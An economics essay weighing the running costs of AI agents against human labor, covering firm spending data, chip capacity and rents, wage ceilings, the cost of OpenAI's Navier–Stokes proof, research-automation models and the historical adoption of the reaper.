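A high AI bill could mean that AI costs more than the labor it replaces, that firms are buying AI on top of their existing labor, or that they are wasting money. Comparing the bill with the payroll, as Catanzaro and Mercor's chief executive did, doesn't show which is true. Suppose a team of ten costs $160,000 a month and spends $200,000 on agents. If the team now produces what 40 people used to, the total is $360,000 instead of $640,000, so AI saves money even though it costs more than the staff. If output hasn't changed, the whole $200,000 is wasted.

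Waste is the easiest of the three to document. Amazon closed an internal ranking of employees by token use after people ran throwaway tasks to raise their rank, according to Axios. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) repeats a report that an unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in a month. InternetUA attributes the spending to managers forgetting to set limits. The report is hard to check, but Uber's experience suggests that avoidable spending was common. Uber doesn't say whether the cheaper requests produced equally good work, so some of its saving may have come from accepting worse results.

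Heavy use of AI may be worth the money. InternetUA cites data from Jellyfish, which tracks software teams, showing that the developers who use AI most are twice as productive but consume ten times the resources. Their extra output therefore costs nine times what an ordinary user spends on tokens. Getting that output from a second developer would cost about $16,000 a month, so heavy use is worthwhile if an ordinary user spends less than about $1,800 a month, which is more than Uber allows for a single tool. But developers who were already productive may use AI more, and a survey by Faros AI found that bugs increased along with output.

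Most of the evidence on staffing suggests that firms buy AI in addition to labor. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) matched Ramp's spending data with workforce records for over 21,000 US firms. Headcount grew by 10% in the two years after adoption, and the growth came entirely from the firms that spent the most on AI per employee. However, adopters were already growing faster than other firms, and even the top spenders initially spent only about $30 per employee a month. Firms with two years of data must also have adopted AI by mid-2024, before agents were common. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a company does when it can buy an agent able to do a whole job.

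Stevens takes the weekday pattern as a sign that employees start and supervise most AI use. That is plausible, but an agent that had replaced a weekday worker might follow the same pattern, because invoices and customer questions mostly arrive during the week.

The spending data also allow a rough check on the cost estimates from METR's tests. The table shows how much human work an agent would do at each level of spending if it cost 3%, 30% or 108% as much as a $120-an-hour engineer. The two higher figures come from correcting for experienced staff and rejected work.

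| Monthly spending per employee | Hours at 3% | Hours at 30% | Hours at 108% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm, $16 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Top 10%, $801 | 223 | 22 | 6 |
| Uber's cap for two tools, $3,000 | 833 | 83 | 23 |
| Top 1%, $10,200 | 2,833 | 283 | 79 |

A full-time employee works about 165 hours a month. At 3%, firms in the top 10% would be getting the equivalent of more than one additional worker for each employee, and those in the top 1% about 17. Gains that large are hard to reconcile with complaints that the spending is difficult to justify. Either much of the money goes to work no one would have paid a person to do, or usable work costs far more than METR's successful runs suggest, and spending data can't show which.

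None of these companies has published both the full cost of the AI work it accepted and the pay of the people it no longer employs, so none has shown that AI costs more than the labor it replaces. In the few cases where both figures are available, AI was cheaper. Cohen describes three employees who built a website in three days with a few hundred dollars of tokens, after an agency had quoted $60,000. The same article says its authors hired one well-paid marketer instead of several at $60,000 each. These success stories were chosen by people arguing for more AI spending, so they show that AI sometimes replaces labor cheaply, but not how often.

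Customer support could provide better evidence. Its share of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, while engineering accounted for 72%. Support teams count the questions they resolve, and Kharazian expects the work to suit cheaper, faster models. Ramp already matches spending to workforce records, so it could test whether firms that buy AI support agents later employ fewer support staff, and measure how much they save.

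## Whether there are enough chips to replace much human labor

Today's token prices are set in a market where few employers use agents in place of staff. One restaurant owner who hands the accounts to an agent doesn't change the price of chips, but if every business did so in the same year, providers would bid against each other for chips, raising chip rents and then token prices. So even if an agent can do a task cheaply today, agents might not be able to replace a whole workforce at that price.

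How far chip rents could rise before people became cheaper again depends on how much a run costs relative to a person. Suppose a run costs 3% of what a person would, and the provider has a 40% margin, so computation makes up the other 60% of the price. If the provider kept the same margin in dollars, chip rents would have to rise about 55-fold before the run cost as much as the person. If half of the runs failed and each check cost 24% of what the person would, a rise of about 14-fold would be enough. If a run cost 30% of what a person would, which is the most favorable estimate against experienced staff, a fivefold rise would be enough even if checking were free.

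### What the chips can produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, enough to fill 48,000 racks of 72 chips each. Epoch assumed that all of them ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, that each request produced 1,000 tokens of output, and that each user received at least 35 tokens per second, roughly the slowest speed that feels acceptable. Dividing the estimated totals by 35 gives the number of users or agents the chips could serve at once.

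| Input per request | Typical use | Output tokens a second | Served at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General requests | 20 billion | 571 million |
| 25,000 tokens | Average coding agent | 6 billion | 171 million |
| 128,000 tokens | Long agent sessions | 500 million | 14 million |

Epoch found that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, assuming that all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from the model Kimi K2.6.

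At those growth rates, spare capacity shrinks by a factor of about three each year. With medium contexts of 25,000 tokens, the surplus would run out in under five months at the high estimate of demand and in just over three years at the low estimate. With the longest contexts, the high estimate of demand was already eight times what the chips could supply. Epoch concluded that a shortage was probably near, and noted that Anthropic had already cut users' quotas at peak hours.

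The tenfold growth in demand is the least reliable number in this forecast. It comes from counts of all the tokens that Google and other providers process, including many processed by small, cheap models. Demand for a model as large as Kimi K2.6 may have grown more slowly. Use of Google's model services, for example, grew only about fourfold in a year.

### From agents to workers

The figures of 14 million and 171 million agents are not the number of workers the chips could replace, because Epoch's calculation leaves out most of the world's AI chips, assumes a fairly small model, and assumes every chip is used for the same task. The next table adjusts for each of these.

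| Running total | Very long contexts | Medium contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the two Blackwell chips | 14 million | 171 million |
| With all other AI chips | 36 million | 429 million |
| With a model that costs 3.75 times as much to run | 10 million | 114 million |
| With a fifth of the chips available for paid work | 1.9 million | 23 million |
| Full-time workers with the same weekly hours | 8 million | 96 million |

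The two Blackwell chips provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the second row multiplies by 2.5. This probably overstates the total, because older chips usually run models less efficiently. The third row uses Epoch's guess that OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 at a 50% gross margin and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 near cost. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's, so on those guesses it costs 3.75 times as much to run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) is the source for the 20% share for paid work, which it calls a conservative assumption. Developers use much of the rest for training and research. The last row accounts for an agent's ability to run all 168 hours of a week, which equals the hours of 4.2 people working 40 hours each.

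The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. On these assumptions, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could have run enough AI to match 8% of those workers' hours if the AI used very long contexts, or nearly all of their hours if it used medium ones.

The figures for long contexts are too low because Epoch's calculation leaves out caching. A stored history of 128,000 tokens takes about 4.5 gigabytes, which the chips have to read once for every new token. At the memory speed Epoch found in real tests, one rack could support roughly 800 agents, each producing 35 tokens a second. All 48,000 racks could run about 38 million agents instead of 14 million, even without speculative decoding. The corresponding share of American knowledge workers' hours would rise from 8% to about 21%. SemiAnalysis points out that storing so many histories also fills the chips' fast memory, so providers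 have to move some of them to slower memory.

An agent may also do more or less work in an hour than a person does. At 35 tokens a second, an agent writes 126,000 tokens an hour. The invented 100-step run described earlier takes 50,000, so an agent could finish about two and a half such runs in an hour. If each run did an hour of human work and half were good enough to accept, the agent would do about 1.3 hours of usable work per hour, slightly more than a person. But if the agent reasoned for another 2,000 tokens before each step, each run would take 250,000 tokens and the agent would do only a quarter of a person's work. Matching one employee would then take four agents running during working hours, or roughly one running day and night.

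### The forecast since May

Epoch's autumn figures show faster growth in capacity to run agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated the 4.6-fold growth mentioned earlier by combining chip sales with a measure of how well each chip runs agents. If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year and demand grows tenfold, spare capacity shrinks by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of three. If demand grows only four- or fivefold, spare capacity hardly shrinks.

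According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing power added each quarter from new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Capacity for agents can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year while the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold, unless each new generation of chips keeps improving faster at running agents than at arithmetic.

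These are estimates of chips sold, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that they include delivered chips that companies haven't yet installed. For most chips, the high end of the estimated range is about twice the low end.

Li and Bye estimate how many AI chips companies could build by the end of 2027 and how many agents those chips could run. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this fast memory, which sits beside the processor, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.9 billion agents could work as many hours as 8 billion employees, roughly the world's population. These totals assume that every chip runs agents all the time. If only a fifth of the chips did,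 agents using the most capable models would work as many hours as 28 million to 140 million employees.

Li and Bye worry more about a glut of chips than a shortage. If a fifth of the chips served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Revenue at the leading developers has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. For that many chips to be used, either demand will have to grow faster or prices will have to fall. Selling all of the capacity at current prices would bring in $13 trillion to $27 trillion a year, more than the $10 trillion that 100 million knowledge workers would earn at $100,000 each, so prices could hardly stay where they are if all of it went on sale.

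### What chips rent for now

Chip rental prices reflect the current scarcity of chips, though published measures differ. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices for November 28.

| Nvidia chip | Rent per hour | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

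The B200 and B300 are the processors in GB200 and GB300 racks. Chip rents can move by 15% in a week, so a single reading is only a rough guide. Readings also depend on whether analysts use completed rentals or advertised prices. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the middle advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

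The difference in rental price between the two older chips, the H100 and the H200, is consistent with a shortage of memory. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has about three quarters more memory, and it rents for more than twice as much.

At the current rent of $9.52 an hour per chip, rather than the illustrative $3, a million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 cost about 48 cents to produce. Moonshot's price of $4 is about eight times that calculated cost, rather than the more than 25 times estimated earlier. This makes Epoch's guess that Moonshot sells near cost somewhat easier to believe.

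### The link between wages and chip rents

If a chip and a person can do exactly the same work, no employer has a reason to pay the person more than the chip would cost. The economist Pascual Restrepo builds on this idea in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), where the computation needed to reproduce a person's work limits that person's wage. For any one task:

highest hourly wage = rent of a chip per hour × chip-hours needed for an hour of human work

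Epoch's figures give a rough value for this limit. With medium contexts, 3.4 million chips run 171 million agents, or about 50 each, and with very long contexts about four each. If a chip rents for $10 an hour and an agent works at a person's pace, the limit is 20 cents an hour with medium contexts and $2.40 with very long ones. For a model that costs 3.75 times as much to run, it is about 75 cents and $9, and caching would bring the $9 down to a little over $3. (These amounts leave out the provider's margin, failed runs and checking.)

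The formula applies only where AI and human labor are perfect substitutes. Customers may pay more than the limit to talk to a person, and employers may do so when they need someone to take legal responsibility or when AI still does the work worse. In other jobs, AI and human labor could come to cost the same either because AI gets cheaper or because workers accept lower pay. Workers who accept lower pay could keep their jobs but would lose income. They would lose their jobs too if the limit fell below the legal minimum wage or what a person needs to live on.

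Wages in general depend on how much work only people can do. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do everything people can. In their model, labor stays scarce and wages can keep rising as long as enough tasks remain for people. Once machines can do every task, wages collapse toward the return on the machines that do the same work. Wages can also fall earlier if automation spreads faster than investors build machines, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks and push down the pay for them.

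### Comparative advantage

Some economists expect people to keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better at everything, because there will never be enough chips to do all the work. Their argument uses comparative advantage, the principle from trade theory that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least.

Suppose a chip rents for $10 an hour and can do five hours of a bookkeeper's work in that time. To compete with the chip on price, a bookkeeper can charge at most $2 an hour. Now suppose drug companies find they can use the same chip for research worth $300 an hour, and they want more chips than exist. Because chips are scarce, the rent rises to $300 an hour, and the most a bookkeeper can charge rises to $60. A restaurant owner who needs five hours of bookkeeping will then hire a bookkeeper at $30 an hour, for a total of $150, rather than rent a chip for $300, even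 though the chip is five times as fast.

The argument is valid, but chips are far from that scarce today. A B200 rents for $9.52 an hour, so somebody is using one for work worth little more than that. For the limit to reach $20 an hour with a model like GPT-5.5, rents would have to rise about twofold with very long contexts and 27-fold with medium ones. For it to reach an engineer's $120, they would have to rise 13-fold and 160-fold respectively. People keep most of their jobs today for other reasons, mainly that agents can't yet do the whole job or that employers haven't adopted them. Comparative advantage would matter more if agents were reliable enough that most employers wanted them at once.

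The principle also doesn't determine how much people will earn. It implies that a person is the cheaper choice for some work, but that work could pay very little. In the example, the bookkeeper earns a good wage only because the chips can be used for something much more valuable.

### Whether supply would catch up

The usual reply is that manufacturers can make more chips, whereas nobody can quickly make more people. If it costs $5 an hour to build, house and power a chip that rents for $300, investors will keep adding chips until there are enough for the most valuable research and the rent falls toward $5. The limit on the bookkeeper's wage then falls to $1. In the long run, the cost of producing computation sets the limit, and scarcity only delays the fall to that level.

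The length of that delay depends on how fast production can grow. A tenfold increase in capacity takes about 18 months if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, and two and a half years if it grows 2.5-fold. Supply appears to be responding to demand. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. In August Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow 70% in its next fiscal year but warned of memory shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026).

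Chip production would be hard to speed up much. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI argues that producing chips faster would require dramatic economic changes. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced AI, so leading developers can still expand for a while by taking a larger share of the existing supply. Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

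However, replacing labor on a large scale would free up money for AI. If employers stopped paying $10 trillion in salaries, a tenth of the savings could fund all of today's AI investment. Money would then be less of an obstacle than building memory factories and power connections, which takes years no matter how much buyers offer.

New demand could also absorb the new chips. If the drug companies in the example kept finding research worth $300 for every chip that manufacturers added, the rent would stay at $300 and the bookkeeper would still be protected. Valuable uses would then have to grow several-fold every year, as fast as the supply of chips.

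A chip shortage would delay replacement most where it saves the least money, because employers who would save more can outbid the others. If chips became scarce enough to make an agent cost $25 an hour, a firm could still save money by replacing an engineer paid $120 an hour, but not a clerk paid $20. The clerk's employer would have to wait for more chips or for a smaller model that could do the job. Epoch expects a milder version of this, in which large models go to coding and other highly productive work while everyday users move to smaller ones.

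## Why AI research and other valuable work can bear high costs

Some buyers will pay for an agent even when a person would be cheaper, because they care more about the result than the savings. In a chip shortage, these buyers can outbid everyone else.

Suppose a fault stops a factory that loses $50,000 for every hour it stands still. An engineer would find the fault in five hours and charge $600. A group of agents working in parallel would find it in one hour and cost $6,000. (These figures are invented.) The cost ratio is 10, but the agents are still the better choice, because they cost $5,400 more and save four hours of production worth $200,000. A buyer gains by paying for AI whenever:

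extra cost of AI < extra value of its result, including the time it saves

If the only engineer who knows the machine is busy for a month, the owner compares the AI's $6,000 cost with the cost of waiting, rather than with the engineer's $600 fee. If no human can do the work, only the value of the result limits what a buyer will pay.

AI companies price their fast modes for such buyers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with slower service at half those prices and a fast mode at double. A run that costs $5 on the slow service therefore costs $20 in fast mode. When an engineer who earns $120 an hour is waiting for the result, the extra $15 is worth paying if it saves at least seven and a half minutes.

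These purchases contradict the premise that employers use AI only where it saves money, but they don't always replace labor. The factory owner no longer needs five hours of an engineer's time, but a company that pays for something nobody could do before hasn't taken work from anyone.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents using an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion output tokens.

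That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as 440 people work in a year. The true number is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents from other problems to this one during the effort.

OpenAI has not published an exact cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put it in the "millions of dollars", and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate of several million from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck. The next table shows what the work would have cost at published prices, but only as an illustration, because the model was not for sale. The last two rows divide the monthly cost of Peter Steinberger's coding agents by 720 hours.

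| Basis | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, slow service | $25 per million | $3.3 million |
| Output tokens, standard service | $50 per million | $6.5 million |
| Output tokens, fast mode | $100 per million | $13 million |
| Agent-hours, Steinberger at normal speed | $4.17 an hour | $3.7 million |
| Agent-hours, Steinberger in fast mode | $18.06 an hour | $15.9 million |

The token estimates leave out input tokens, which made up more than half of the bill for the 100-step run described earlier. Steinberger's rates include input, but his agents mostly used an older model and did different work.

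All of these totals are well above the $1 million prize for solving the problem, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim. The problem also has no clear practical value, according to Metz in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. OpenAI began the work after hearing rumors that AI had helped solve two problems of this kind. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The proof also advertised OpenAI's next model, and that publicity may have been worth more to the company than the prize.

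Speed mattered because most of the credit for a proof goes to whoever publishes it first. Willison (2026) suggests that news of an unpublished solution may now alone lead a rival to spend millions of dollars to publish first.

Someone else might have produced the result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent most of a year on closely related problems, with help from AI models, and announced their own results 12 hours before OpenAI did. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI may therefore have paid mainly to get the proof sooner. Buckmaster has also asked whether his team's use of OpenAI's tools contributed to OpenAI's proof. OpenAI says it saw none of the team's work but can't rule out that data derived from their use of its tools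 helped improve its models.

One part of the project can be compared with human labor. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours for the translation, or about 66 years of full-time work. A comment under that post puts the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million. At $100 an hour, the human labor would have cost $13.3 million, so the computing cost would be 8% to 15% of the labor cost. Both costs are rough estimates, but AI was probably much cheaper here as well as faster.

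### Cheaper proofs and failed attempts

Other mathematical results have cost far less. During the same effort, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents spent about 50 hours proving a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. At Steinberger's rates, those roughly 5,000 agent-hours would cost $21,000 to $90,000.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on the main question. Willison (2026) understood that each problem cost less than $2,000, but noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

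In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom counted failures as well as successes. They gave each of five AI systems up to $300 per problem to solve 68 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). If it used the whole budget, each solution cost $10,200 including failed attempts, 34 times the limit for a single problem.

The cost of the Navier–Stokes effort is also higher when failures are included. OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems it tried, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's standard price. More than half of those tokens went to other problems, including Millennium Prize problems for which OpenAI announced no solution. A buyer who didn't know in advance which problem AI would solve would have to pay for attempts at all of them.

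### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

AI research is a more important case than mathematics, because AI companies can use the results to improve their products. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median member of its research organization used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At those rates, 250 working days of inference would cost more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. These figures cover people who build research infrastructure or manage projects as well as those who run experiments.

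Most companies would not allow such spending. Uber, for example, caps spending on each coding tool at $1,500 a month, or about $70 per working day. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. The token costs of OpenAI's heaviest users probably exceed that salary already.

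In total, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organization. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people.

OpenAI's figures also imply a minimum cost for an hour of agent time. If 10% of the staff use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day. Dividing that by 3.1 agent-workdays gives a minimum of about $300 per agent-workday, or $38 an hour. This is nearly a third of the $120 an hour an engineer costs, and about ten times the $3.60 implied by METR's successful runs.

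However, the $3.60 is for work that would take a person an hour, while the $38 is for an hour of the agent's own time. If an agent did four hours of human work in each hour, its cost ratio would be about 8%, before counting failures and the time people spend directing it.

The agents mostly assisted researchers rather than replacing them, and researchers spent time directing them. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome, so the true success rate could be different. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

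Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell in 2026, which is one sign that agents are replacing human help. One team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements.

### How fast the spending is growing

Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently doubled about every month. Its fitted trends allow the growth rate to change at a certain date, so this rate applies to a recent acceleration, not the whole year. According to Willison (2026), a chart published by OpenAI shows median daily spending near zero in February, around $150 in June and July, and roughly $600 by late August.

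Growth at that pace can't last, because the median researcher would reach $7,000 a day within four months and about $2.5 million a day within a year.

Part of the increase may come from higher prices rather than more work. Willison guesses that spending jumped when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for that model as for GPT-5.6 Sol. If researchers had switched entirely from Sol to Astra, the price difference would explain a 2.5-fold rise, and the remaining 1.6-fold rise would come from using more tokens. Still, they chose the more expensive model, which suggests that its extra ability was worth the price to them, or that nobody made them consider the price.

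### What the computation costs a laboratory

OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices. In 2025, it charged paying customers nearly three times what their computation cost. At that ratio, the median researcher's $600 of daily usage would cost OpenAI about $200, and the heaviest users' $7,000 would cost about $2,400. The markup on its newest models may be different.

But the true cost of running research agents depends on what the chips would otherwise be doing. If they would have served customers, OpenAI loses that revenue, and the cost is close to the list price. If they would have been idle overnight, the extra cost is little more than the electricity. The median researcher's agents could therefore cost anywhere from a few dollars to $600 a day.

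OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* suggests that the company's chips are rarely idle. Between 2023 and 2025, its computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts and its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, so revenue per gigawatt was about $10 billion at both dates. OpenAI believes that more computation would have brought in customers faster. The figures are consistent with that claim but don't prove it, because growing sales also lead a company to buy more chips.

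Chips can also go to training and experiments. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra after finding early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The next week, the computation used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17% from a larger base, offsetting about 85% of the decline, so researchers had found another use for most of the chips within days. These chips were training models rather than running coding agents, but a laboratory with experiments waiting also has to weigh running agents against using the chips for those experiments.

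Research agents can still be worth their cost because a small improvement can save a lot of money on a very large budget. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A method that reduced such spending by 1% would save almost $100 million a quarter. One quarter's savings would pay for about 57 researchers to each use $7,000 of tokens every working day for a year. The best agent in METR's speed contest achieved a gain of 1.5%, which would be worth $1.5 million on a $100 million training run if the improvement carried over to a model of that size.

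### How expensive research can make AI cheaper

A laboratory pays for a discovery once and can use it in every later call to its models. Suppose a group of research agents costs $10 million and finds a way to make inference 1% cheaper. The savings would cover that cost after $1 billion of usage, about what OpenAI spent on inference each month in late 2025.

Agents could find such savings wherever human researchers have found them. OpenAI gives this as one reason for pursuing automated research, which it says "can bring down the cost of advanced intelligence". According to Metz, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called the Navier–Stokes effort a "very expensive process" and added that running costs tend to drop as companies improve their efficiency.

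OpenAI's prices have continued to fall. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Better chips, competition or human research could have caused these drops, so we can't tell from them how much research agents contributed.

Employers benefit only when a laboratory passes its savings on instead of keeping them as profit or using them to run more research. Research agents also compete with customers for chips. If a laboratory's own use of chips grows much faster than its supply, customers could face higher prices or tighter usage limits before the research lowers any costs.

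### Whether AI research can keep accelerating itself

If cheaper and more capable agents do more research, they could make the next agents even cheaper and more capable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when this process would keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. He calls that outcome a software-driven intelligence explosion.

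Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computation produces on those tasks. Better work on a task is equivalent to more work on it in the model, so doing a task better for the same cost counts as a gain in efficiency.

AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, AI would do its share of the tasks very cheaply, but the tasks left to people would hold up research. If AI only became more capable, the same chips would be spread over more and more tasks, without increasing the total amount of AI labor.

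New ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the one before. The model therefore requires both kinds of progress to outpace the research effort behind them. In simplified form, the conditions are:

efficiency returns = E / R > 1

capability returns = C / ((1 − σ) × R) > 1

E is the growth rate of efficiency, R is the growth rate of research effort, and C is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do. All three are continuous yearly rates. The number σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. At σ = 0, it can't do so at all, so the tasks that AI can't do hold research back the most.

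Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research effort 2.4-fold, based on staff numbers at AI companies. Those rates give efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. If the returns were about 6% lower, the condition would fail.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more computation. Based on the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling appears to let AI do about 60% of the work it couldn't do before. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold.

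Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so efficiency is more likely to be the limit. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

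The efficiency estimate combines four sources that disagree widely. Gundlach and colleagues measured the quantity closest to the one the model uses, and found a 3.2-fold yearly gain from algorithms on GPQA Diamond. Used alone, that figure would raise efficiency returns to about 1.36. The lowest of the four estimates, a gain of about 9% a year, would put returns at about 0.1.

Roodman's more recent figure of a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given score would support the opposite conclusion. Excluding the 1.43-fold hardware gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, it would imply efficiency returns of about 2.6. But some of that fall probably came from shrinking profit margins, which don't increase the amount of research a chip can do.

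The capability estimate may be too high. The model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. But OpenAI's researchers often had to step in even when an agent completed a task of four to eight hours. If agents still need that help, the share of research that only people can do is shrinking more slowly than the horizons suggest.

The model also counts only the computation that runs research agents, not the chips that researchers need to test ideas. Tadepalli calls those chips one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and experiments were the largest expense in METR's speed contest. A thousand cheaper agents would produce little if they all had to wait for the same chips.

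Other simplifications may lead the model to understate the chance of an explosion. In the model, AI never learns to do all of the research, though some experts expect it to do nearly all of it within a few years. The model can also represent an AI that is much better than any person at choosing what to study only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

The 37% of simulations in which only capability improves fast enough are the most relevant to what employers would pay to run AI. In that case, AI could learn new kinds of work faster than it becomes cheap to run. Prices might still keep falling, because the simulations hold the number of chips and researchers fixed, while laboratories are adding both.

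## Earlier machines that worked before they were cheap

Farmers, spinners, factory owners and telephone companies took years or decades to adopt machines that already worked. In each case, the machine at first cost more than the labor it saved, but the delay continued after it became cheaper. Only the first part of each delay is comparable to one caused by the running cost of AI.

Historians disagree about how much of these delays was due to habit and how much to cost. A farmer who didn't own a reaper in 1850 may have been slow to change his ways, or he may have worked out that owning one would lose him money.

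### The reaper and the size of the farm

Before the reaper, American farmworkers cut grain by hand with a cradle, a scythe fitted with a frame to catch the stalks. A horse-drawn reaper did the same work with fewer people. According to Olmstead's *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (1975), Obed Hussey sold the first reaper in 1833, and the first wave of popular buying came in the mid-1850s.

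In 1966 the economist Paul David explained the gap with a break-even farm size. A reaper costs its owner about the same each year whether he cuts 10 acres with it or 100, but it saves wages on every acre. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, sets out David's rule as:

threshold acres = c / (L × w)

L is the number of days of labor the reaper saves on each acre, w is the daily wage, and c is the yearly cost of owning the machine:

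c = (d + 0.5 × r) × C

C is the purchase price, d is the share of that price the machine loses each year through wear, and r is the interest rate. The formula applies interest to only half the price because the machine's value falls from the full price to zero over its life.

Whether a machine is cheaper than the labor it replaces can depend on how much the buyer uses it. In an invented example, a reaper costs $130, lasts ten years and saves half a day's labor per acre, while the wage is $1 a day and interest is 6%. Owning the reaper costs $16.90 a year, so it saves money only on farms with more than about 34 acres of grain. It costs half as much as the labor it saves on a farm with 68 acres, and twice as much on a farm with 17.

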